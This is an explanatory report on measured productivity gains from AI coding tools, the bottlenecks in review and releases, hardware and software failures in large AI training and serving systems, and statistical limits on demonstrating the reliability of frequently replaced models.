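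By then, many developers were unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, although lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably contributed. Between 30 and 50 percent said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. People who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

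METR believes the true gain is probably larger than the trial measured, but considers the data very weak evidence of how much larger. Rapid adoption of AI tools had made the gain harder to measure, because such a trial needs people who will still work without them.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers between February and April. It asked separately about speed (how long the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more their work was worth because of AI). The two differ when people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive chart in a tenth of the usual time, but the chart may add little to the project.

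The median answer was 3× for speed and between 1.4× and 2× for value, depending on how the value question was worded. On one version of that question, respondents estimated 1.3× for March 2025 and 2× for March 2026, and predicted 2.5× for March 2027.

These are opinions, and METR's trial had shown that such opinions can be very wrong. METR's staff, who knew about that trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. Seven people reported value gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

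### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. He and colleagues analyzed company records covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after first using it, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Output rose about 12 percent when developers started using AI and kept rising as they used it more, reaching 1.46 times its level before they started.

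The rest of the increase appeared across all developers at the same time in early 2026. Better models or automated review could have caused it, but so could something unrelated to AI. He and colleagues therefore put AI's total effect between about 1.5× and 2.09×. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because developers chose how much to use the tools, and more productive developers may have used them more. Two stricter methods gave gains of only about 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

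The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total, even though a public target also gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

The gain varied with how heavily developers used AI and with the age of the code. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, average users gained 5 to 26 percent, and light users gained nothing. Using AI raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the increase was only 12 percent, and it could have been due to chance. This fits METR's early finding that AI did not help experienced developers on mature projects.

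The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. That is reassuring about the quality of each change, but users may still have seen more failures. If a company makes twice as many changes a month and each is as likely as before to cause a failure, it will have twice as many failures. Counting reverts also misses defects that nobody has noticed, defects fixed without undoing the change, and code that will be hard to maintain.

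### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier who never adopted it, because an apparent non-user from the same period might have been using AI privately. They then measured how much more the adopters' output had changed than their matches' 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

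The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which write and edit code alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which work on a task alone.

| What the researchers counted | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All three generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | 17.3× |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | 2.8× |
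| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | 1.5× |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | 1.3× |

The last column adds up effects from separate groups of adopters, so it does not describe one set of developers who went through all three generations. Coding agents often write longer code for the same task, which may inflate the first row, but this can't explain why releases rose so much less than commits.

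The figure for releases is the least certain. Most developers had published no release in the weeks before adoption, so the researchers had to leave them out. Nearly all of the 20 percent gain from interactive agents came from people who adopted Claude Code, and the estimates for two rival agents were close to zero. The count also treats every release as equal, so it would show no gain for a team that kept its usual schedule but put twice as many features into each version.

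People may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would make the tool look more useful than it is. To check for this bias, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a popular non-AI tool for packaging programs. Its adopters made 23 percent more commits in the long run. Some of that increase may be a real benefit of Docker, so 23 percent is a rough upper limit on the bias. This is well below the 109 percent increase for interactive agents.

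#### Why the gains shrink

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. If g is the factor by which the earlier stage's output has grown and human effort stays the same, the values they fitted imply that the next stage grows by

[0.75 × g^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3).

The exponents come from their estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* is 0.25. It measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value this far below 1 means extra code is of little use without extra human effort. For autocomplete, g is 3.28 for lines of code. The formula predicts gains of 55 percent in files changed, 30 percent in commits and, after three more stages, 9 percent in releases. The measured gains were 51, 36 and 10 percent.

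With an unlimited supply of code, g^(−3) becomes zero and the formula gives a gain of only 9.5 percent in releases. Interactive agents raised releases by 20 percent, which suggests that they also help with later stages. Pull requests are stronger evidence, since they rose far more than the model would predict if agents only wrote code. The bottleneck is therefore moving toward the end of the process as tools improve. The data on agents stop in December 2025, so newer models may have moved it further.

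Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps had appeared in several online stores since mid-2025, with a sharp rise in Apple's. But total use of new apps in their first three months had not grown in any of the four stores they examined. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

### What eight times the code is worth

The most striking workplace figure comes from Anthropic, an AI developer, where the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

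Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what the extra code implies for research. In the simplest version of the calculation, a researcher's total output grows by

U = M^β,

where M is the growth in code and β is the share of time that the researcher spent coding before AI. If that share was half, eight times the code gives the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times the research. If AI writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, as a rough estimate from METR's first trial suggests, the real growth in code is 4.4-fold. Kwa's more detailed model, which assumes that AI speeds up important code less than other code, then gives about 2×.

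Kwa's central guess is 2.5×, though some colleagues at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly between coding and other work. They may not, because people also write code that is fun to make but barely useful.

It also assumes that code and other research work can replace each other fairly well. Kwa thinks an elasticity of substitution below 0.5 is implausible for Anthropic, because at 0.3, AI would have had to make coding over 100 times faster for the company to produce eight times the code. The GitHub study's estimate was 0.25. The difference may arise because that study concerns a different kind of work, or because many of the extra lines at Anthropic add little.

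A company's progress depends on computing power as well as people. Kwa cites a suggestion by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the pace of research grows roughly as researchers' output to the power of 0.55. On that basis, 2.5 times the output per researcher would make research about 1.7 times as fast. That agrees with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had sped up its progress by well under a factor of two.

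Figures from OpenAI also suggest growth, though less clearly. Epoch AI asked three AI models to estimate how long an unaided engineer would need for each change to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Among 41 core contributors, the share of working days with changes estimated at more than 24 hours in total rose from 2 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 8 percent a year later. It had dropped to about 1 percent in between, and the first figure is based on only 101 days of work. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built something else.

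### Choosing and running experiments

AI researchers code mostly to run experiments, and progress also depends on which experiments they choose. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models and human experts make that choice, separately from how well they code. The models and experts designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent wrote and ran the programs for all of them. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip.

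The eight tasks included choosing training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. Twenty-four experts took part, at least two on each task, and the researchers kept the best human attempt at each. They scored a model by how much less computing it needed than the expert to reach the same result. If the expert needed 20 chip-hours and the model needed 10, the model's *compute multiplier* was 2.

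The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost about a thirtieth as much as one by a human expert. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. At the recent pace, it would grow 16-fold in a year. The interval for the doubling time is 1.7 to 5 months, so the yearly gain could be anywhere from 5-fold to about 130-fold.

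The quality of the final results, measured against the expert's score, has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, or about 1.8× per year, without accelerating. The two trends can differ because scores often rise slowly late in a project, so an expert may need many more hours to match a slightly better result. Applying the 16-fold rate to research quality would therefore greatly overestimate how fast quality improves.

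The tasks had clear scores and quick feedback, which much research lacks, and Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems in advance. Results are less favorable in studies that leave more of the choice to the model. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had six leading models read seven recent papers and propose follow-up experiments. A separate AI agent attempted all 415 proposals. AI auditors judged 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper and were not obvious. The models' top-ranked experiments were better than a random pick, but not demonstrably better than the ones they wrote down first.

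*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares AI proposals with the papers that human researchers went on to publish. Some proposals matched nothing in the field's later work. Experts who did not know which ideas came from AI rated these proposals as less feasible and less likely to succeed than human papers that differed just as much from the rest of the field.

Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone off course and had models propose the next step. An AI judge preferred the model's step over the researcher's 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent for the best model of April 2026. When the researcher's next step was good, the judge preferred the model's only about 20 percent of the time. Models may therefore be useful for catching mistakes before they are ready to direct the work.

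### Review and testing

More code means more to check. At the company that doubled its output, the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. He and colleagues found that people did more reviewing in total, but that the company kept up mainly by moving review to automated tools, so people checked a smaller share of the changes:

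| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

After the mandate, pull requests that the company labeled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also took 22 percent longer to go from first commit to merging or closing. Even so, developers were finishing more changes per month.

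*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports the opposite, that people merge agents' pull requests faster on average than human ones. The comparison does not adjust for task difficulty, and agents may get simpler tasks. Pull requests from four of the five agents also drew more comments than human ones, so reviewers were not simply approving them.

At companies that build AI, people also tend to review a smaller share of code changes when AI does more of the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organizations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, although this gap disappears when the analysis adjusts for how much each person contributed. For developers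 who run fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30 percent, but it was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before such agents existed, so part of the difference comes from who these developers are.

#### Whether automation will remove the bottleneck

One objection to calling review a bottleneck is that AI can do it too. The company in He and colleagues' study began letting software approve some changes without a human, and the share of changes it reverted did not rise. Anthropic has an AI reviewer read every proposed change. After testing the reviewer on old code, Anthropic estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that had got past skilled engineers and caused incidents on its chatbot's website.

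An AI reviewer that catches a third of those bugs is a valuable addition to human review, but it would still have missed the rest. Developers' experience also suggests that AI review only partly solves the problem of handling more code. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), only 1 percent of survey respondents had never used AI in review. Interviews suggest that people turn to AI reviewers because they have too much to review. Many also spend time checking whether the AI's comments are right.

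Automated tests are also an incomplete check. METR's *Notes* summarize a March 2026 experiment in which AI agents wrote fixes that passed a standard set of tests, but the projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of them.

Automated review has made approving changes less work and allowed companies to merge more of them. It is still uncertain whether it keeps software as dependable as human review did, because reverts are a crude measure of dependability and some problems take longer to appear than these studies lasted.

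Faster coding does not shorten every step of AI development. A three-month training run still takes three months unless the company buys more chips or finds a more efficient method. None of these studies recorded how long a company takes to evaluate a finished model and approve its release, so there is no measured trend in the time from an idea to a dependable AI model.

### Whether process still changes slowest

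Before AI coding tools, the development process probably improved more slowly than hardware or software. Lines of code per engineer at Anthropic stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, while the price-performance of chips grew by about 1.5× per year and most estimates of algorithmic progress were higher. The data come from one company, and lines of code are a poor measure of productivity, but the pattern fits Brooks's argument that most of the difficulty in software development lies in deciding what to build.

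Companies can now adopt a new development process faster than they can replace a data center or design a chip. At Google and Anthropic, AI went from writing a minority of new code to writing most of it in under two years. One company that doubled its output moved most of its review to software within months.

The rate of improvement depends on the measure. Pull requests per developer at that company grew about 1.9× per year, faster than the price-performance of chips but slower than most estimates of algorithmic progress. The company was unusually keen on AI, so other companies have probably gained less. METR's survey suggests that the value of people's work grew about 1.5× over the year to March 2026, which would match the rate for chips, but it relies on respondents' own estimates.

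The number of releases has grown much more slowly. Three generations of tools increased it by 1.3× over the three and a half years from mid-2022 to the end of 2025, an average of less than 1.1× per year. By that measure, the development process was still changing more slowly than hardware or software at the end of 2025. The current rate may be higher, because the count doesn't measure how much each release contains and the data mostly predates the large increases in output that companies reported in 2026.

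## Failure logs and incident reports from AI systems

The studies of AI coding tools mostly follow a code change only until it is merged or released. To learn what happens afterward, researchers rely on failure logs published by a few operators of large computer clusters and on companies' reports of incidents in their services. The hardware logs are the most detailed, because one faulty chip can stop a training run that uses thousands of chips, and operators then have to find the faulty one.

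### How often large training runs stop

In most large training runs, every chip does its share of a step and exchanges results with the others before the next step begins. If one server fails, the rest wait while the operators restart the whole job from a saved copy. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training job on about 16,000 H100 chips stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of those stops, for example to upgrade firmware, the low-level software built into hardware. The other 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours. Meta attributed about 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Even so, training made progress more than 90 percent of the time.

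The stops were frequent because there were so many chips, each of which was fairly dependable. One stop every 3.1 hours across 16,384 chips is one stop per chip about every 50,000 hours, or nearly six years. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses the same figure for the H100. If servers fail independently at a constant rate λ, the chance that one server runs for a time t without failing is e^(−λt). The chance that N servers all do so is e^(−Nλt), so the mean time to the first failure is 1/(Nλ), which halves when the number of servers doubles.

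Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, measured failure rates on two Meta clusters of A100 chips, the generation before the H100. The worse cluster had 6.50 failures per 1,000 servers per day. A job on 16,384 chips needs 2,048 servers with eight chips each, so it would have

2,048 × 6.50 / 1,000 = 13.3 failures per day,

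or one every 1.8 hours. The same rate gives very different results for other job sizes:

| Chips in the job | Servers | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 154 days |
| 1,024 | 128 | 29 hours |
| 16,384 | 2,048 | 1.8 hours |
| 100,000 | 12,500 | 18 minutes |

Failure rates are averages, and failures don't occur at regular intervals. *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* (Hoffman and Smith, 2026) calls a 0.01 percent failure rate "a daily guarantee" at 10,000 chips. If each chip has a 0.01 percent chance of failing on a given day, there would be one failure a day on average, but about 37 percent of days would have none.

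Restarting also takes longer on a larger system. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs lost 3 to 5 percent of its time to failures. At 100,000 GPUs, they expected a failure every 18 minutes and found that a restart took up to 10 minutes, which would leave as little as 8 productive minutes out of every 18, or 44 percent. Reconnecting the GPUs alone took about 200 seconds at 98,000 GPUs, compared with 17 seconds at 16,000.

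One interruption every 18 minutes is more frequent than the 1/N rule predicts from the smaller job. That job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, which would mean one every 50 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, assuming eight per server. A system spread over several buildings may fail more often per server, or the researchers may have used a more cautious failure rate. The rate matters because a 10-minute restart every 50 minutes would still leave 80 percent of the time for training.

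To reduce the time lost when a server fails, Meta divided the training job into groups of several thousand GPUs, each with a full copy of the model. Only the failed server's group restarts, and the others carry on. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the pause from 10 minutes to 3 and would raise productive time from 44 to 80 percent. Epoch AI argues that keeping saved copies in GPU memory would make training practical on more than a million GPUs. Better software can reduce the time lost to failures even if the chips fail as often as before.

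Real failures are also less independent than the formula assumes, because some servers fail repeatedly. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) covers a cluster of 63 servers on which a group of companies trained a language model. Three of the servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job. Removing a few bad servers can therefore lower the failure rate of the whole cluster. At Meta, unexpected interruptions fell from about 3.8 per 1,000 servers per day in the Llama 3 run to 2.3 in the later job. Faulty GPU processors, once the leading cause, accounted for only 7.4 percent of the later interruptions, after engineers had fixed specific faults and begun isolating bad GPUs more aggressively.

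### Whether newer chips fail more often

The Lablup cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 chips (Blackwell generation) had 17 failures in 55 days, or one every 78 hours. *SIGMA* (Microsoft Research, 2025) describes a cluster of more than 1,600 AI chips of a new, unnamed type. This cluster had 5.5 disruptions per day at first. The 1/N rule allows these clusters to be compared on the same scale, again assuming eight chips per server for the Meta clusters.

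| Cluster | Chips | Mean time between failures, scaled to 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Kokolis and colleagues, first cluster | A100 | 30 hours |
| Kokolis and colleagues, second cluster | A100 | 82 hours |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | H100 | 51 hours |
| *From Detection to Recovery* | B200 | 39 hours |
| *SIGMA*, first months | New type | 7 hours |

The figures show no clear trend across Nvidia's generations. The two A100 clusters differ by a factor of 2.8, and the H100 and B200 figures fall between them. The sources also count different things. Lablup's 17 failures include servers that only slowed down, while Meta counted stops in a single job. In *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors*, Papka, Gropp and colleagues (2025) compared 10,693 A100s at three supercomputers and also found differences between sites, along with shared patterns.

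A comparison within one organization removes some of these differences. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 448 A100s and 608 H100s at a supercomputing center in Illinois. An H100 had an uncorrectable memory error every 89,000 hours on average and an A100 every 283,000 hours, so the rate was 3.2 times as high on the newer chip. Most of that gap comes from the amount of memory, since each H100 had 96 gigabytes and each A100 had 40, a factor of 2.4. The error rate per gigabyte was about 1.3 times as high on the H100s, but that difference could easily be chance, because the logs contain only 24 such errors on H100s and 34 on A100s.

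Other parts had far fewer recorded failures on the H100s. A small control processor on the chip failed 3,857 times on the A100s and 3 times on the H100s. NVLink, the connection between neighboring GPUs, had 1,922 errors on the A100s and none on the H100s. The A100 log covers about 4.6 times as many GPU-hours, which explains only a small part of the difference. The researchers credit tighter packaging and better drivers, the programs an operating system uses to control a chip. They also suspect that the newer system logs NVLink errors differently. Some of the apparent hardware improvement may therefore come from better software or a change in record keeping.

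NVLink problems were prominent again in Blackwell systems, causing 5 of the 17 failures on the B200 cluster, more than any other named fault. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, August 2025) reported that the copper connections in NVIDIA's 72-chip GB200 racks were still unreliable after long testing, and that tools for diagnosing them were inadequate. No one had yet completed a large training run on these racks, but NVIDIA later used GB200s for a late stage of training Nemotron 3 Ultra.

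#### Chip age and chip design

A new design usually arrives in a new cluster, so the effects of design and age are hard to separate. Weak parts tend to fail early, so a cluster's first months can be its worst. *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports 13 faults in a new cluster's first month of full operation, 5 in the second and 3 in the third. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a group of language models, also suggests that training on a brand-new cluster made faulty GPUs more likely.

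The Microsoft cluster changed the most. In its early months, the median time between failures on jobs of more than 1,440 chips was 2.67 hours. By July 2025, jobs on 2,048 chips had run for more than 79 hours without interruption. At the earlier failure rate, the chance of such a run would have been about one in a billion, so the improvement was real. The chip design stayed the same. Many early jobs had failed within 20 minutes, which suggested that some servers were already faulty, and Microsoft began testing each server before giving it work. Better testing and the early failure of weak parts probably both contributed to the improvement.

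The chips' ages may also have affected the comparison in Illinois. The H100 log covers 146 days soon after the chips entered service, while the A100 log covers 895 days. Early failures could have made H100 memory look worse than it would over a longer period. They can't explain why the H100's other parts did better, because early failures should have made those parts look worse too.

The software for a new chip is also immature. Microsoft's engineers found that one of the chip vendor's programs computed gradients (the corrections used in training) incorrectly, and that another gave different results for identical blocks of numbers. They took four days to trace one unstable run to a numerical bug. In such cases, they found it hard to tell whether the system or their own training recipe was at fault.

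### Silent data corruption

*Silent data corruption* is a wrong result from faulty hardware that triggers no error message. GPU memory stores extra bits that reveal many kinds of errors in the stored data, but if a processor multiplies two numbers incorrectly, the result is usually just another number, and the program has no correct answer to compare it with. Training also varies randomly from step to step, so a small error may look like ordinary noise.

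Running a calculation twice doesn't always show whether a chip is faulty. GPU programs may add numbers in a different order each time to save time, and rounding can then make a healthy chip give slightly different answers. Salpekar and colleagues built a test that turns off these speed optimizations and runs identical training steps on many servers. Any server whose saved copy differs from the others is suspect. The test might still miss a defect that appears only under a full training load, since it runs more slowly and uses the chip differently.

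Meta attributed six of the 419 unexpected Llama 3 interruptions, or 1.4 percent, to silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that such corruption occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. In Meta's later job, corruption and other numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, 5.5 percent of the total. The higher share doesn't prove that corruption became more common, because the category is broader and engineers had better ways of finding it.

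Those 37 interruptions came from only seven servers, but each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. Engineers worked out which server held them and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. An error that large is relatively easy to notice, but smaller errors that go undetected are missing from the logs.

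According to *LLM-PRISM*, demanding training workloads can trigger defects that the manufacturer's tests missed. A team could therefore start seeing errors after changing only its software, even though the defect had been in the chip from the start.

### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

A service can also give worse answers when no chip is faulty. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) explains why some users of its Claude models had received poor responses since August. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and each needs its own optimizations. The company aims for the same quality on all of them, so it has to check every change on several combinations of chip, code and model.

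The first bug appeared on August 5, when Anthropic's system began misrouting some short requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers that the company was preparing for requests of up to a million tokens. Those servers gave worse answers to the short requests. At first, the bug affected only 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent many more short requests to those servers, and the proportion reached 16 percent in the worst hour on August 31. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so some users had repeated problems while others had none. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

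The second bug came from a configuration error that Anthropic introduced on its TPU servers on August 25. An optimization meant to save time sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Answers to English questions could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and some generated code had obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

The third had a longer history:

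1. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU version occasionally dropped the most probable next token. They added a workaround.
2. They later found the cause. The model calculated probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but Google's compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the TPU, converted some steps to 32-bit to make them faster. Steps that should have agreed on the most probable token sometimes did not.
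3. On August 26, 2025, they deployed new code to fix this mismatch and removed the workaround, which seemed unnecessary.
4. The workaround had also been hiding a separate compiler bug. To save time, the code used an approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, and with certain models and batch sizes, the method returned completely wrong results.

The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. Anthropic began reversing the change on September 4 and switched to an exact method. Engineers found that the exact method was no longer as slow as it had been, so the original reason for the approximation mostly no longer applied.

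#### Why the evaluations missed them

Anthropic tested changes with benchmarks and safety evaluations, and released them to a small group of users first. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a corrupted token did not necessarily lower its score. The benchmarks were also noisy. Suppose a model normally answers 70 percent of 1,000 questions correctly. Chance alone typically moves that score by about 1.4 percentage points. If 0.8 percent of the requests went to the wrong servers and all of those answers were wrong, the score would fall by less than 0.6 points.

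A test can detect a routing error only if it passes through the live routing system. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and planning to run them continuously on the systems that serve users. Its privacy rules had also limited engineers' access to the conversations that went wrong, which made the bugs harder to reproduce.

Anthropic took 30 days to begin fixing the routing error, and in that time it made the three other changes that caused or worsened problems. Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, so users' complaints did not point to a single cause. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change. Deploying less often would have made the causes easier to find but delayed useful fixes.

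### Mismatched versions

Training systems have similar problems. When the companies in the Lablup report first used their B200 chips, not all the software was ready. Some programs would not compile because Triton, a widely used tool for writing GPU code, did not yet support the new version of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. The error was visible, which made the problem easier to diagnose than the token bugs at Anthropic.

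In 2026, Salpekar and colleagues reported a firmware bug that made storage drives stop accepting new data. It contributed to a category of faults that had been negligible in the previous version of Meta's system but accounted for 18 percent of interruptions in the newer one. Meta's automated tools found and removed the affected servers, so the problem was less confusing than Anthropic's. Meta logs these failures under hardware, although the cause was software inside a device. The share of failures logged as hardware may therefore be a poor guide to whether physical parts wore out.

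Software can account for part of an apparent speed difference between chips, as in the MLPerf results. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) compares builds of vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, on identical chips, and traces some of the gap between Nvidia's B200 and the newer B300 to the use of different builds.

The broadest evidence on mismatches comes from people who run open models on their own computers. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 705 failures that users of the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models reported on GitHub by April 2025. Two researchers independently classified each failure. They attributed 45.7 percent to the software and hardware environment and 25.4 percent to users' settings. Typical problems included programs that needed conflicting versions of a library, code that would not compile for the user's GPU, and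 8-bit number formats that the user's software did not support.

About 61 percent of the failures were crashes. Some had nothing to do with versions, and 79 involved memory problems, most often a GPU that ran out of memory. The sample overrepresents visible failures, because people are more likely to report a crash than a slightly worse answer. Nearly two-thirds of the reports concerned Qwen models. The study covers problems reported to model developers, so it can't provide a failure rate for serving programs such as vLLM, whose users may report bugs elsewhere.

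Small tests can miss problems that appear only at full scale. On the B200 cluster, a storage bottleneck slowed jobs on about 60 servers but had not appeared in tests on two to four. At Microsoft, poorly chosen starting values for part of a large model made training unstable, which did not happen with smaller models. The mistake wasted 15 days of training, and engineers took 14 days to find it.

### What the logs leave out

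Operators decide which failures to publish. Hong, Lian and colleagues observed in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) that reliability data on autonomous systems are scarce because companies consider them sensitive. Most of the cluster logs come from organizations that were presenting a successful training run or a new recovery method, so clusters that performed badly and never improved are probably underrepresented. Anthropic's report is unusually detailed, and the company said it does not normally share this much about its infrastructure.

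Most published logs also omit the information needed to test whether uneven change causes failures. They give the time of a failure and the part that failed, but seldom list recent changes to drivers, firmware, models or settings. Kokolis and colleagues provide more of this information by linking shifts in their clusters' failure rates to driver bugs and new health checks. A new check can raise the recorded rate simply by finding faults that operators used to miss.

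Even a complete list of changes would leave some doubt about which one caused a fault, because companies change several things at once. The strongest evidence comes from reproducing the fault, or reversing one change and seeing the fault stop. Anthropic confirmed the compiler bug in its Haiku 3.5 model. It could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there as a precaution, so it never established whether Sonnet 4 had been affected.

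## What past reliability shows once a part has been replaced

When operators swap a failed chip for another of the same design, the record of the old chips still helps them predict how often the new one will fail. But when engineers replace a model with a new version, the weights and training data may all be different, so they have to decide how much of the old version's record still applies. If they decide that none of it does, they have to start the record again from zero.

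### How many clean tasks a claim needs

Suppose a system has a probability p of failing on any one task. If the tasks are independent, the chance of n tasks in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper limit on p after such a clean run is the value that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

With any higher failure probability, a clean run of that length would have been less than 5 percent likely.

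| Limit to be shown | Clean tasks needed | Time at 1,000 checked tasks a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | about 58 years |

A company that checks 1,000 tasks a week and moves to a new model every eight weeks gets only 8,000 checked tasks per version. If none fail, they support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 2,700, which the company reaches just as it retires the version. A single failure would raise that limit to about 1 in 1,700. Even a model that failed only once in a million tasks would get no better result than 1 in 2,700, because the company replaces it before collecting more evidence.

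The difficulty is older than language models. As *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recognizes that testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the tasks are independent, that they represent real use, and that the checker notices every failure. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) explains why all three assumptions are doubtful for language models. Requests may belong to the same conversation or depend on the same retrieved documents, so one cause can produce many failures or none. If the company's 8,000 tasks were 800 groups of ten near-identical requests, they would support a limit of only about 1 in 270. A checker that missed a fifth of failures would raise the limit by a quarter.

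How well the test represents the user's work can matter even more. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent on one reading test and 55.2 percent on another. A user whose work was four-fifths the easier kind would see GPT-4o succeed about 84 percent of the time, and a user with the opposite mix about 62 percent.

Some safety engineers reject failure probabilities for software altogether. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that methods built for random hardware faults do not suit software, whose failures are systematic and go away only when someone changes the design. Zhao answers that a failure probability describes a program together with its users. Even if the program always fails on the same inputs, nobody knows in advance which inputs those are or how often users will send them.

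### Models that count the remaining faults

Engineers have long had to assess programs that keep changing. *Software reliability growth models* use the history of failures and fixes to predict how often a program will fail next.

The Jelinski–Moranda model, from 1972, assumes that a program starts with N faults, that each causes failures at the same rate φ, and that programmers remove a fault perfectly as soon as it causes a failure. After k fixes,

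failure rate = φ × (N − k).

With 50 faults that each cause 0.01 failures a day, the program fails every two days at first. After 40 fixes, it fails every ten days. Engineers don't know the initial number of faults, N, or the failure rate per fault, φ, so they estimate both from how quickly the gaps between failures lengthen.

The Goel–Okumoto model, from 1979, treats failures as a random process in which the expected total by time t is

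a × (1 − e^(−bt)),

where a is the number of failures expected in the long run and b sets how quickly they appear. If a is 50 and b is 0.01 per day, the failure rate falls from 0.5 a day at the start to about 0.18 a day after 100 days.

Even for ordinary software, it was unrealistic to assume that every fault causes failures at the same rate. Zhao cites a 1984 study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

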